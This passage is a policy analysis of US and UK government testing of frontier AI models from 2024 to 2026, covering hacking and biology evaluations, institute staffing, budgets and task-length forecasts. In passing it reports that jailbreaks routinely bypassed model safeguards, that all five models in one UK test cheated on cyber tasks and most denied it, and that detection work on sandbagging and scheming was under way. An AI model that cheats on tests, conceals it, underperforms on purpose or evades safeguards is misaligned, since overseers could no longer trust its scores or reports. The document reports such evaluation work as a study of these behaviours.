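In the hacking tests, a model had ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. Most of the differences between models were small. UK AISI had 14 tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience. Sonnet led on these by 36 percent to 29 percent, or five tasks to four. On the Center's 40 challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14.

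The margins of error in the technical report support the same point. When every attempt is counted separately, Sonnet averaged 26.5 percent on the 40 challenges, with a standard error of 6.6 points, and o1-preview averaged 25.8 percent. The standard error is the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would have taken about 160 challenges. The challenges came from competitions between human teams, and none of the four models solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

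UK AISI also tried helping Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to find out how much a human partner would have to contribute. One task required the model to exploit three weaknesses in a system. Sonnet reliably found two, but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one even after several hints. In another task, UK AISI supplied the right strategy and part of the code, but Sonnet still couldn't write a working attack.

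For biology, the Center used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did clearly worse than PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did on tables. On DNA and protein sequences, it scored well below the experts without tools, but slightly above them when the Center gave it programming tools with biology software. Testing it only without tools would therefore have understated what a competent user could do with it. UK AISI did not publish its biology results for either model.

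The clearest finding was that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. The Center tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used its own jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. The o1 test did not cover safeguards.

The o1 test involved more of the government. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped the Center with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The pre-release o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so both institutes adapted their agents. NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Even so, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. On most other tests it did about as well as models already on the market, and in software engineering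 it did worse.

The scores from the two tests are not directly comparable. Sonnet scored 57 percent on the machine-learning tasks in November. NIST lists the same Sonnet among the comparison models for December, but the best score it reports for those models is 49 percent. Either the Center had changed its set-up or it left Sonnet out of that comparison.

The institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They also acknowledged that they had tuned their agents for the Claude models, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. They spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could do. The biology questions covered ordinary laboratory skills and left out knowledge of weapons.

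The Center's tests of Sonnet also relied on public benchmarks and jailbreaks, which any well-equipped laboratory could have run on the day the model came out. Early access let the government start sooner and gave it some useful practice. The public got a summary of the Sonnet tests on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and of the o1 tests on 18 December, two weeks after that model's release.

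### What became of the assignments

These tests let the Center say it had examined two models before release, as NSM-25 required, although Sonnet had come out two days before Biden signed the memorandum. TRAINS had been set up, and the NNSA was already testing Claude. The Center's guidance for developers had to build on a draft about the misuse of models that NIST had published in July 2024, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The NSA had lent experts to the o1 test, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it built its own testing capability on time, because that work was classified from the start.

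Every deadline in the first table fell after Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 but initially left the memorandum in place. LawAI, a legal research institute, had observed before the inauguration that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations.

Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 "an outdated document" that had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. These complaints concern how agencies buy and use AI, which took up much of NSM-25, and have little to do with testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. Critics also focused on the government's use of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objected that the replacement dropped a detailed framework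 for protecting civil rights and liberties.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also dropped the testing assignments, and does not list which agency examines new commercial models for which danger. It is mostly about getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It asks the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. It is not addressed to the commerce secretary, as Biden's NSM-25 was. An executive order the same month gave the NSA its separate role in judging models' cyber capability.

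TRAINS, through which agencies share experts, outlasted the memorandum that had prompted it. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from that year, reported that TRAINS would assess companies' models before release.

### Public or private testers

NSM-25 rested on the assumption that government agencies should do the testing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption by looking at who checks what in nine other fields. Eight were American: aircraft safety, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth was the European Union's system for auditing large online platforms.

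They found that governments do more of the checking themselves when an industry has a few large firms and the audits are what they call critical. This means that failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the evidence is sensitive. Aircraft and nuclear plants meet most of these conditions. There are too many radio devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one does little harm, so the government supervises private auditors who do that work.

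Stein and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means a public body or a firm that the government appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine audits favors private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

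They apply the procedure separately to each part of the job, because different organizations can design a test, run it, and judge the results. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that bear on national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Under government supervision, private firms could check a company's management and security practices and run "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

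By this reasoning, only a state could do the NNSA's work, but a supervised private firm could have done much of what the Center did in 2024, because multiple-choice questions and public hacking challenges are black-box tests. The Center still had good reason to run them, since Stein and colleagues also advise public bodies to learn by doing audits themselves. In several of the industries they studied, governments began by doing inspections themselves and passed some of the work to private auditors once the methods were standard.

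There is a good case for using private evaluators from the beginning. They can hire and pay as they like, compete to develop better tests, and take on extra work when several models arrive in the same month. A new president can't dismiss their staff. They may also test for risks that the government doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the nonprofit METR also assessed the upgraded Sonnet. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) includes tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which examined whether the model would deceive and scheme against its users. The two governments' published tests had no section on deception or scheming.

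When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so that the company will hire it again. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that such conflicts of interest make audits worse. Private evaluators may also keep what they learn to themselves, and most lack the clearances for nuclear work. Having the government appoint the evaluators would remove much of the conflict of interest, especially if they were funded by the public or by a levy on the whole industry, but it would also bring back some of the delays of public contracting.

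The study describes how these industries arrange their audits but does not measure how well the audits work, an important weakness that it acknowledges. An arrangement common in dangerous industries can still fail. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

A government that does its own testing also needs far more people than a small institute has. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds. They divided the number of officials who do comparable work in other industries by each industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. Aviation had 1,822 such officials for $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 per billion, which gives around 720 for AI. The same calculation gives about 160 based on medical devices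 and about 1,700 based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

That is a tenfold range, and revenue is a poor guide because an AI company can double its sales without releasing any more models to test. Stein and colleagues also estimated the work for a single model from the bottom up, assuming the risks prove serious. Running standard benchmarks would take one to three people one week. Expert red-teaming, building tools to draw out hidden abilities, studying how people use the model, and measuring its effects on society would each take 10 to 100 people one month. Together, those four tasks come to between 40 and 400 person-months. Testing ten major models a year would therefore take about 33 to 333 full-time staff, not counting the work of judging the results.

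## 2023 to 2026: Britain's institute as a comparison

Britain already has a testing team of the size that Stein and colleagues had in mind. UK AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, compared with one in the British government in June 2023.

### Recruiting the team

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in April 2023 with £100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In a progress report that October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he recalled finding that the science department employed a single full-time researcher on frontier AI, who had three years' experience.

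Hogarth ran the taskforce like a start-up and published updates like the ones start-ups send investors. He measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 to 50 in 11 weeks and to 150 by the end of October. The measure is odd because one veteran adds as much as several beginners, and someone who has published research for years may never have tested a model for danger. But it publicly committed the government to hiring specialists.

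The first recruits included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and three research groups outside the big companies, Computer Weekly reported. The director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had run Sunak's domestic private office. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, arrived in October and later became chief technology officer. While the taskforce was still hiring, 11 partner organizations helped with its work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behavior by models.

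The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The table gives its technical headcount from the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, *Fourth progress report* (2024) and website.

| Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October 2023 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 |
| October 2026 | More than 100 |

The Center started later and more slowly. When it got its first director in February 2024, the British were already testing unreleased models.

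### Pay, money and computers

Hogarth called recruitment the hardest challenge the taskforce had faced. Companies' pay had risen sharply, and researchers also wanted the prestige of working at a leading laboratory. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote.

The institute still pays much more than a government office normally could. A 2026 recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, places its technical post outside the civil service's framework for digital and data specialists. The salary combines a base and a "technical allowance".

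| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 percent of the total. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so the institute can pay an exceptional specialist more through the allowance alone. The government also pays 28.97 percent of the base into a pension, but nothing on the allowance. Some people join on secondment from another employer instead. The institute may be able to hire applicants of any nationality if they pass the security checks.

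The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year. Even if all 100 technical staff earned the top rate, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of the total. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff and research grants, among other things.

Congress allowed the Center up to $10 million in 2024. At $1.30 to the pound, employing 100 people on the lowest British technical salary, with pensions, would have cost about that much.

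UK AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the taskforce helped set up. Hogarth wanted the computers for work that had been hard to do outside the companies, such as large-scale studies of what happens inside a model. Testers who only send questions to a company's model need few chips of their own, because the company runs the model.

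### What the institute learned

By early 2024, about six months before the Center signed its first agreements with developers, the institute had tested one frontier model ahead of its release. In April 2024 it tested models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards.

Beaumont (2025), then director of Britain's institute, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. That is about 14 a year. By Stein and colleagues' estimates, testing that many thoroughly takes between 47 and 467 people. The institute had only about 30 technical staff in mid-2024, so it probably examined some models much more lightly than others.

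For two years, the AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, it published two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from about one in ten in early 2024 to about half. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which normally require about ten years' experience.

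The institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, if models can complete one-hour tasks today, they would be able to complete eight-hour tasks in two years. The trend may not continue at this pace, but officials can use this kind of projection to plan. Whittlestone and Clark had hoped governments would get such projections by repeating the same measurement.

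In 2026 the institute also measured how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which officials need to know for planning. In the water-pump example, the government would have learned from this how long Halden's safeguards would be useful. The institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that relies on a closed model's safeguards to keep a hacking ability from becoming widely available may therefore have less than half a year to repair the software at risk.

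Another test, in July 2026, raised doubts about how far anyone can trust such scores. The institute gave five frontier models cyber tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that cheats may get credit for an ability it lacks, so testers have to read the transcript of the test as well as the score. The institute had already begun analyzing transcripts in 2025. It was also working on ways to detect *sandbagging*, where a model hides its ability during a test and so scores too low.

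### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The institute's work on safeguards had the most direct effect on companies' products. According to Beaumont, in 2025 it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse from end to end and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing safeguards that work on a wide range of harmful requests. That September, OpenAI said it had made engineering changes in response to some of the institute's reports, and Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak.

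These repairs made attacks harder but not impossible. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for the trends report. However, when it compared two models released six months apart, its experts took about 40 times as long to break the newer one. This is good evidence that developers can improve their safeguards when they try. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since the companies that invite government experts to attack their products are probably the ones that take the problem most seriously.

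Beaumont also says that a project with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That figure counts successful attacks in a public competition. Many attacks can exploit the same flaw, so developers had fewer than 62,000 separate flaws to fix.

### Close to the prime minister

Ministers have influenced what the institute studies. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still did research beyond security, and later that year it published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI changes people's political opinions.

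The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. The government's website lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still names the science department. In September 2026 Leung became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the prime minister's new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties mean a worrying result can reach the prime minister quickly, but no law protects the institute from a prime minister who would prefer not to hear it. A Conservative government created the institute, and it has so far kept working under Labour.

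### Access without a legal right

The institute cannot compel a developer to provide a model. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the institute's staff but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In June 2026 another minister told the House of Lords that the institute had early access because developers respected it.

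The institute benefits from being respected. Developers get free advice from people who can find flaws their own staff missed, so they have an incentive to keep coming back. But the institute can't stop a release. The Labour member Anneliese Dodds made this point in the Commons in May 2026, when she called for compulsory vetting. According to Westminster Brief, she said the institute's pre-release work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. Her example is a stronger argument against the voluntary system than against the institute's testing, because even a perfect test would have left the decision with Grok's developer.

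On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their report, which said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

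The administration official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was fairly new, because the two governments had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024.

The United States has a reasonable case for going first. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, giving more groups access makes a leak more likely, and American defenders may want time to repair their systems. But British defenders, who also have hospitals and banks to protect, would start later. The United States would also lose a second opinion from a team that had tested more than 30 models.

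Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The institute had more than 100 specialists and a large budget, but it could not prevent this.

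The restriction appears to have been brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters asked the White House and both companies for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Even with permission to share a model, a company could still choose not to.

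The next day the AI Security Institute published its plans for technical standards, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In it, the institute named the Center as a partner and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

Unlike Britain, the European Union began with legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of frontier models, because the office also handled matters such as research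 funding and support for European companies. Before the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, much of the office's work on these models went into a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. By December 2026 the office had held the powers for only four months, too little time to show whether it could test models as well as Britain does.

### How far the British example applies to the United States

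Britain's experience is good evidence that a government can recruit a capable testing team within a year or so, but it does not prove that the United States could do the same by copying the institute's structure. Sunak gave the taskforce money and personal backing before it had produced anything, and the institute could set its own pay and recruit abroad. US agencies face tighter rules on pay and generally have to hire citizens. They would also be recruiting in the country where the leading companies pay most, while a researcher who wants to stay in London has fewer employers to choose from. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024 to reach American specialists.

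In other ways the United States has the easier task. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and so is Alphabet, which owns London-based Google DeepMind. The US government also has nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies whose knowledge British testers can use only if Washington shares it. And the White House apparently kept a model from a foreign government's testers just by asking. A US testing body with that kind of influence and a staff like UK AISI's could probably see more than UK AISI ever has, though it would work for the same White House that decided who could have access to that model.

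## 2025: a wider mandate, a small budget and the task of looking ahead

### A new name and a different list of duties

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate, since its agreements with developers were voluntary.

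Much of its work carried over. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the Center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, write guidelines and work with other agencies on test methods. It would also be industry's main government contact for testing.

The biggest addition was work on foreign AI. In 2024 the Center had published tests only of American models. Lutnick now wanted it to compare American and foreign systems, track how widely people adopt the foreign ones, and check those for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

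Lutnick told the Center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The main omission was loss of control. Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned that subject to the Center and stayed in force for another year, so the Center could still study it, although its own department no longer asked it to.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about testing, since in January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described the Center as a hub of technical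 expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Carvao's worry is more convincing about independence, because an office ordered to secure American dominance of AI standards has a reason to play down a serious flaw in an American model.

### What the Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the White House gave the Center many more tasks in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is mostly about faster innovation, data centers and exports, but more than a dozen of its recommended actions involve the Center. The table lists those most relevant to what the government knows about AI.

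| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The Center leads, with developers and expert agencies |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and compare its abilities with those of American AI | The Center leads, with national security agencies |
| Check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | The Center |
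| Help agencies run their own evaluations, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year | NIST and the Center |
| Fund research into how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attack | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA leads, with the Center and the National Science Foundation |
| Gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the Center and White House offices |
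| Help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | The Defense and Homeland Security departments, the Center and intelligence agencies |
| Compare how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI | The Defense Department, with the director of national intelligence |

The research on controlling models restored part of what the June list had left out, but as a subject for study rather than something to test before a release.

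The White House justified testing American models by arguing that, because American companies are ahead, the dangers in their models show what adversaries will soon have. UK AISI's later finding on open-weight models supports this reasoning, but a gap of four to seven months gives little warning.

One recommendation is that agencies, including NIST, the Center, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" so that the government can keep offering "cutting-edge evaluations and analysis". The White House also wanted a talent exchange, with advice from OPM, so that agencies could quickly lend each other data scientists and software engineers. The plan set no number of recruits, salary or deadline, and it came with no money. An exchange also cannot increase the government's total number of specialists, so if the Energy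 Department lent the Center its only expert on AI and pathogens, the department would have none left.

### Who should write the tests

A week later, in a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained how he thought the work should be split. CSIS published the transcript as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

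Kratsios described a biological evaluation as slow manual work in which experts try to get dangerous information out of a model. The government already employs such experts at its national laboratories, so he wanted departments such as Energy to supply them and build the tests there. The Center's job would be measurement science. Nobody has settled how to measure a model reliably, and one biologist's questioning is hard to repeat at scale or in another country. He wanted NIST to develop methods that others could use, for example a bank that needs to know whether a model will leak its customers' data.

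This division of labor makes sense for weapons, for the reasons that led the NNSA to test Claude. It fits less well with the Action Plan, which put the Center in charge of the tests as well as the methods. The Center could still fill that role by arranging access and setting the procedure while the laboratories ask the questions. But if it seldom works with unreleased models, its standards will soon fall behind the technology.

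Kratsios also said that evaluating catastrophic risks was important but must not drive AI policy, as he thought it had under Biden.

### The case for a single lead

In November 2025, Egan and colleagues at CNAS started from the Action Plan and asked what it would need to work. They wanted the government to make the Center its lead agency for AI risks. Other agencies would keep their specialists, and any of them could get technical advice about a model from the Center. A separate White House group, led jointly by the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, would coordinate policy and prepare responses in advance.

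Their main argument is about information that exists but that nobody combines. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that agencies had held the necessary intelligence separately. Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. Before the government created a single aviation agency in 1958, several agencies and the military shared responsibility for safety, argued over it and enforced the rules weakly. Egan and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a plane crash is easy to recognize and an AI failure may not be.

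A lead agency still needs information to analyze, and they doubted that companies would keep disclosing it voluntarily. Disclosure can hurt a company. Critics attacked Anthropic after it disclosed that Claude Opus 4, if told to take initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. In later tests, several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another frontier developer not to work with the government on weapons tests, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation.

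One remedy is to protect employees who speak up. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and many AI dangers are not illegal. In the water-pump example, a Halden engineer who told the government about the model's attacks might have no protection, because Halden had broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025, would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress had not acted on it by November. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also suggested a secure reporting line to the Center or the Bureau of Industry and Security, and possibly payments to compensate for a ruined career.

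These protections would help most when a company already knows about a danger and is hiding it. They would not help with a danger that no one at the company has tested for, so Egan and colleagues also asked the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Center to draw up a fallback plan that would make reporting and pre-release testing compulsory if voluntary cooperation failed. The plan would first need a settled legal basis. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rule, had expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. The planners could also consider protecting companies from liability in return for information.

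A prepared plan would save months in a crisis, but it is hard to decide when to use it. Egan and colleagues would wait for evidence that voluntary measures are failing, but the most likely sign is that companies stop sharing information with the government, which officials may not notice. A fixed trigger would work better. For example, the government could require testing once a leading developer has released two models in a row without offering them to the Center.

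### A budget of $59.2 million

Egan and colleagues estimate that the Center received $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, out of just under $1.1 billion for NIST. The range is wide because the money came from two sources. Congress carried its 2024 allowance of up to $10 million over into 2025. In July 2024, a federal fund for modernizing technology announced a grant of another $10 million, but agencies usually have to repay the fund's grants within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 percent of that grant and repaid 20 percent.

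The CNAS report's appendix sets out what a properly funded Center would cost. It starts from a salary of $190,000, just under the maximum on the main federal pay scale. It adds 30 percent for benefits such as insurance and retirement, and 50 percent for overheads:

$190,000 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.50) = $342,000 per employee

| Item | Staff | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber experts | 10 | 3.42 |
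| Biology experts | 10 | 3.42 |
| Experts on Chinese Communist Party influence in models | 10 | 3.42 |
| Experts on risks from foreign adversaries | 5 | 1.71 |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | 6.84 |
| Information security specialists | 10 | 3.42 |
| Leadership | 5 | 1.71 |
| Liaison with companies, agencies and other countries | 10 | 3.42 |
| Operations and legal | 10 | 3.42 |
| Other | 10 | 3.42 |
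| **All staff** | **100** | **34.20** |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | | 20.00 |
| Computing | | 5.00 |
| **Total** | | **59.20** |

(The appendix prices the security specialists at $3.40 million, which is $20,000 less than ten employees would cost. The table corrects this, and the total then adds up.)

The total is three to six times what the Center was getting, but less than UK AISI's £66 million a year. It is about 0.05 percent of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024.

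The figure is more useful as a guide to scale than as a plan. Only 55 of the 100 employees would be subject experts or evaluation scientists. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing ten major models a year would take 33 to 333 people, so 55 would be enough only if most of the tests were fairly light. The budget funds as many experts on Communist Party influence as on biological weapons. It has no separate line for chemical weapons, loss of control or forecasting, although the general scientists could cover some of that work.

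The salary assumption is the one most likely to be wrong. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its own evaluation team. If the Center had to pay its 55 experts and scientists $300,000 each, and benefits and overheads rose in proportion, each would cost $540,000 and the total would reach about $70 million. Congress would also have to keep providing the money, and the budget proposals it was considering that autumn would have given the Center far less.

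### Arguments against one central lead

People who object to a single lead agency mostly point out that the expertise is spread across several. CSET would divide the work among them. The NSA and the Center would look for ways to protect models from theft, the national laboratories and the Center would run classified weapons tests, and the Department of Homeland Security would prepare for emergencies. Either the Center or the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive companies' sensitive reports. Each agency would do what it already does well, and nobody would have to persuade the NSA to take direction from a small office in a standards agency.

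Seniority is a related problem. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, argued when he introduced Kratsios that no single department can lead policy on a technology that affects all of them, and that only the president's office can. Kratsios wanted the agencies that already oversee medicine, vehicles and finance to regulate AI in their own fields. His position is more an argument against a central regulator than against a central testing body, because a medical regulator could still use the Center's test results.

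A single lead is also easier to redirect. Lutnick changed the Center's priorities with one announcement. If the NNSA and the NSA run their own tests, a politician who wants to stop the government from looking at some danger has to change several agencies' orders. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that as long as disclosure is voluntary, the lead would also have to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

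Much of the disagreement disappears if "lead" means an office that collects every agency's results and can explain them. The government badly needs such an office, since under the 2024 memorandum nobody had to combine the Center's findings with the Energy Department's. The case for a lead that also controls the other agencies' tests is much weaker, because the government would lose the benefit of a second opinion and the Center had neither the clearances nor the staff to do the work.

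### Projecting progress from the length of tasks

Officials cannot learn from any of these arrangements what models will be able to do next year. The simplest way to predict this is to choose a measure, apply it to each new model, and extend the trend. Test scores are a poor choice because they cannot exceed 100 percent. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 36 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent a year later. Another rise of the same size would have taken the 2025 score to 118 percent, but GPT-5 scored 85 percent.

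The length of the tasks a model can do has no such ceiling. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and find the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. By this measure, which METR developed, GPT-4 could handle five-minute software tasks in March 2023, and GPT-5 could handle 137-minute tasks in August 2025.

137 ÷ 5 = 27.4, and log₂ 27.4 ≈ 4.8 doublings

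29 months ÷ 4.8 ≈ 6 months per doubling

With a doubling time of *d* months, the expected length *t* months after August 2025 is 137 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes. December 2026 is 16 months later, so a six-month doubling time gives about 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours, which is nearly two working days.

Other published measurements give different speeds. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks doubled about every eight months. Egan and colleagues also mention that the length of software tasks nearly tripled in the 180 days before the Action Plan, which implies a doubling about every four months. The last column below shows when each trend would reach a task that takes an expert 40 hours, which is how long we assume a skilled attacker needs to write the attack on the water pumps.

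| Doubling time | Task length in December 2026 | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 36.5 hours | End of 2026 |
| 6 months | 14.5 hours | September 2027 |
| 8 months | 9 hours | May 2028 |

The three trends start from the same point, but after 16 months the fastest is four times as high as the slowest, so an official should plan for a range of dates. If the pumps need a year of repairs and the fastest trend holds, the work should have started at the end of 2025. On the middle trend, after adding the lag of open-weight models, anyone could download a model with the ability from roughly early 2028.

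Such lines can be wrong for several reasons. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit doesn't show that the trend is steady. If GPT-4 had managed eight minutes instead of five, there would have been only 4.1 doublings, one every seven months instead of every six. Timing long tasks also takes a lot of skilled work. Three experts each attempting ten 40-hour tasks would need 1,200 hours, so the scale tends to have the fewest tasks at the long end, which matters most. Models that cheat can also inflate the results.

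The causes of a trend can also change. Progress comes from more computing, better methods and more data, so a shortage of chips or a new way of training would change the pace. A threshold based on training compute has the same weakness. The skills in the test may also differ from the skill that matters. Computers can easily check software, which makes it easier to train on, so a model that improves quickly at programming may improve slowly at growing viruses. Finally, a 50 percent success rate is too low for an engineer who wants to leave a model unsupervised at a power station, but higher than a persistent attacker needs, so dangerous use could begin well before the trend reaches 40 hours.

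Even a rough projection is more useful than none if someone updates it. When the Action Plan came out, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the United States had no permanent office to identify important technologies early and compare the country's position with its competitors'. Intelligence agencies usually studied foreign countries, the Commerce Department studied American industry, and the two rarely combined their work.

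### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

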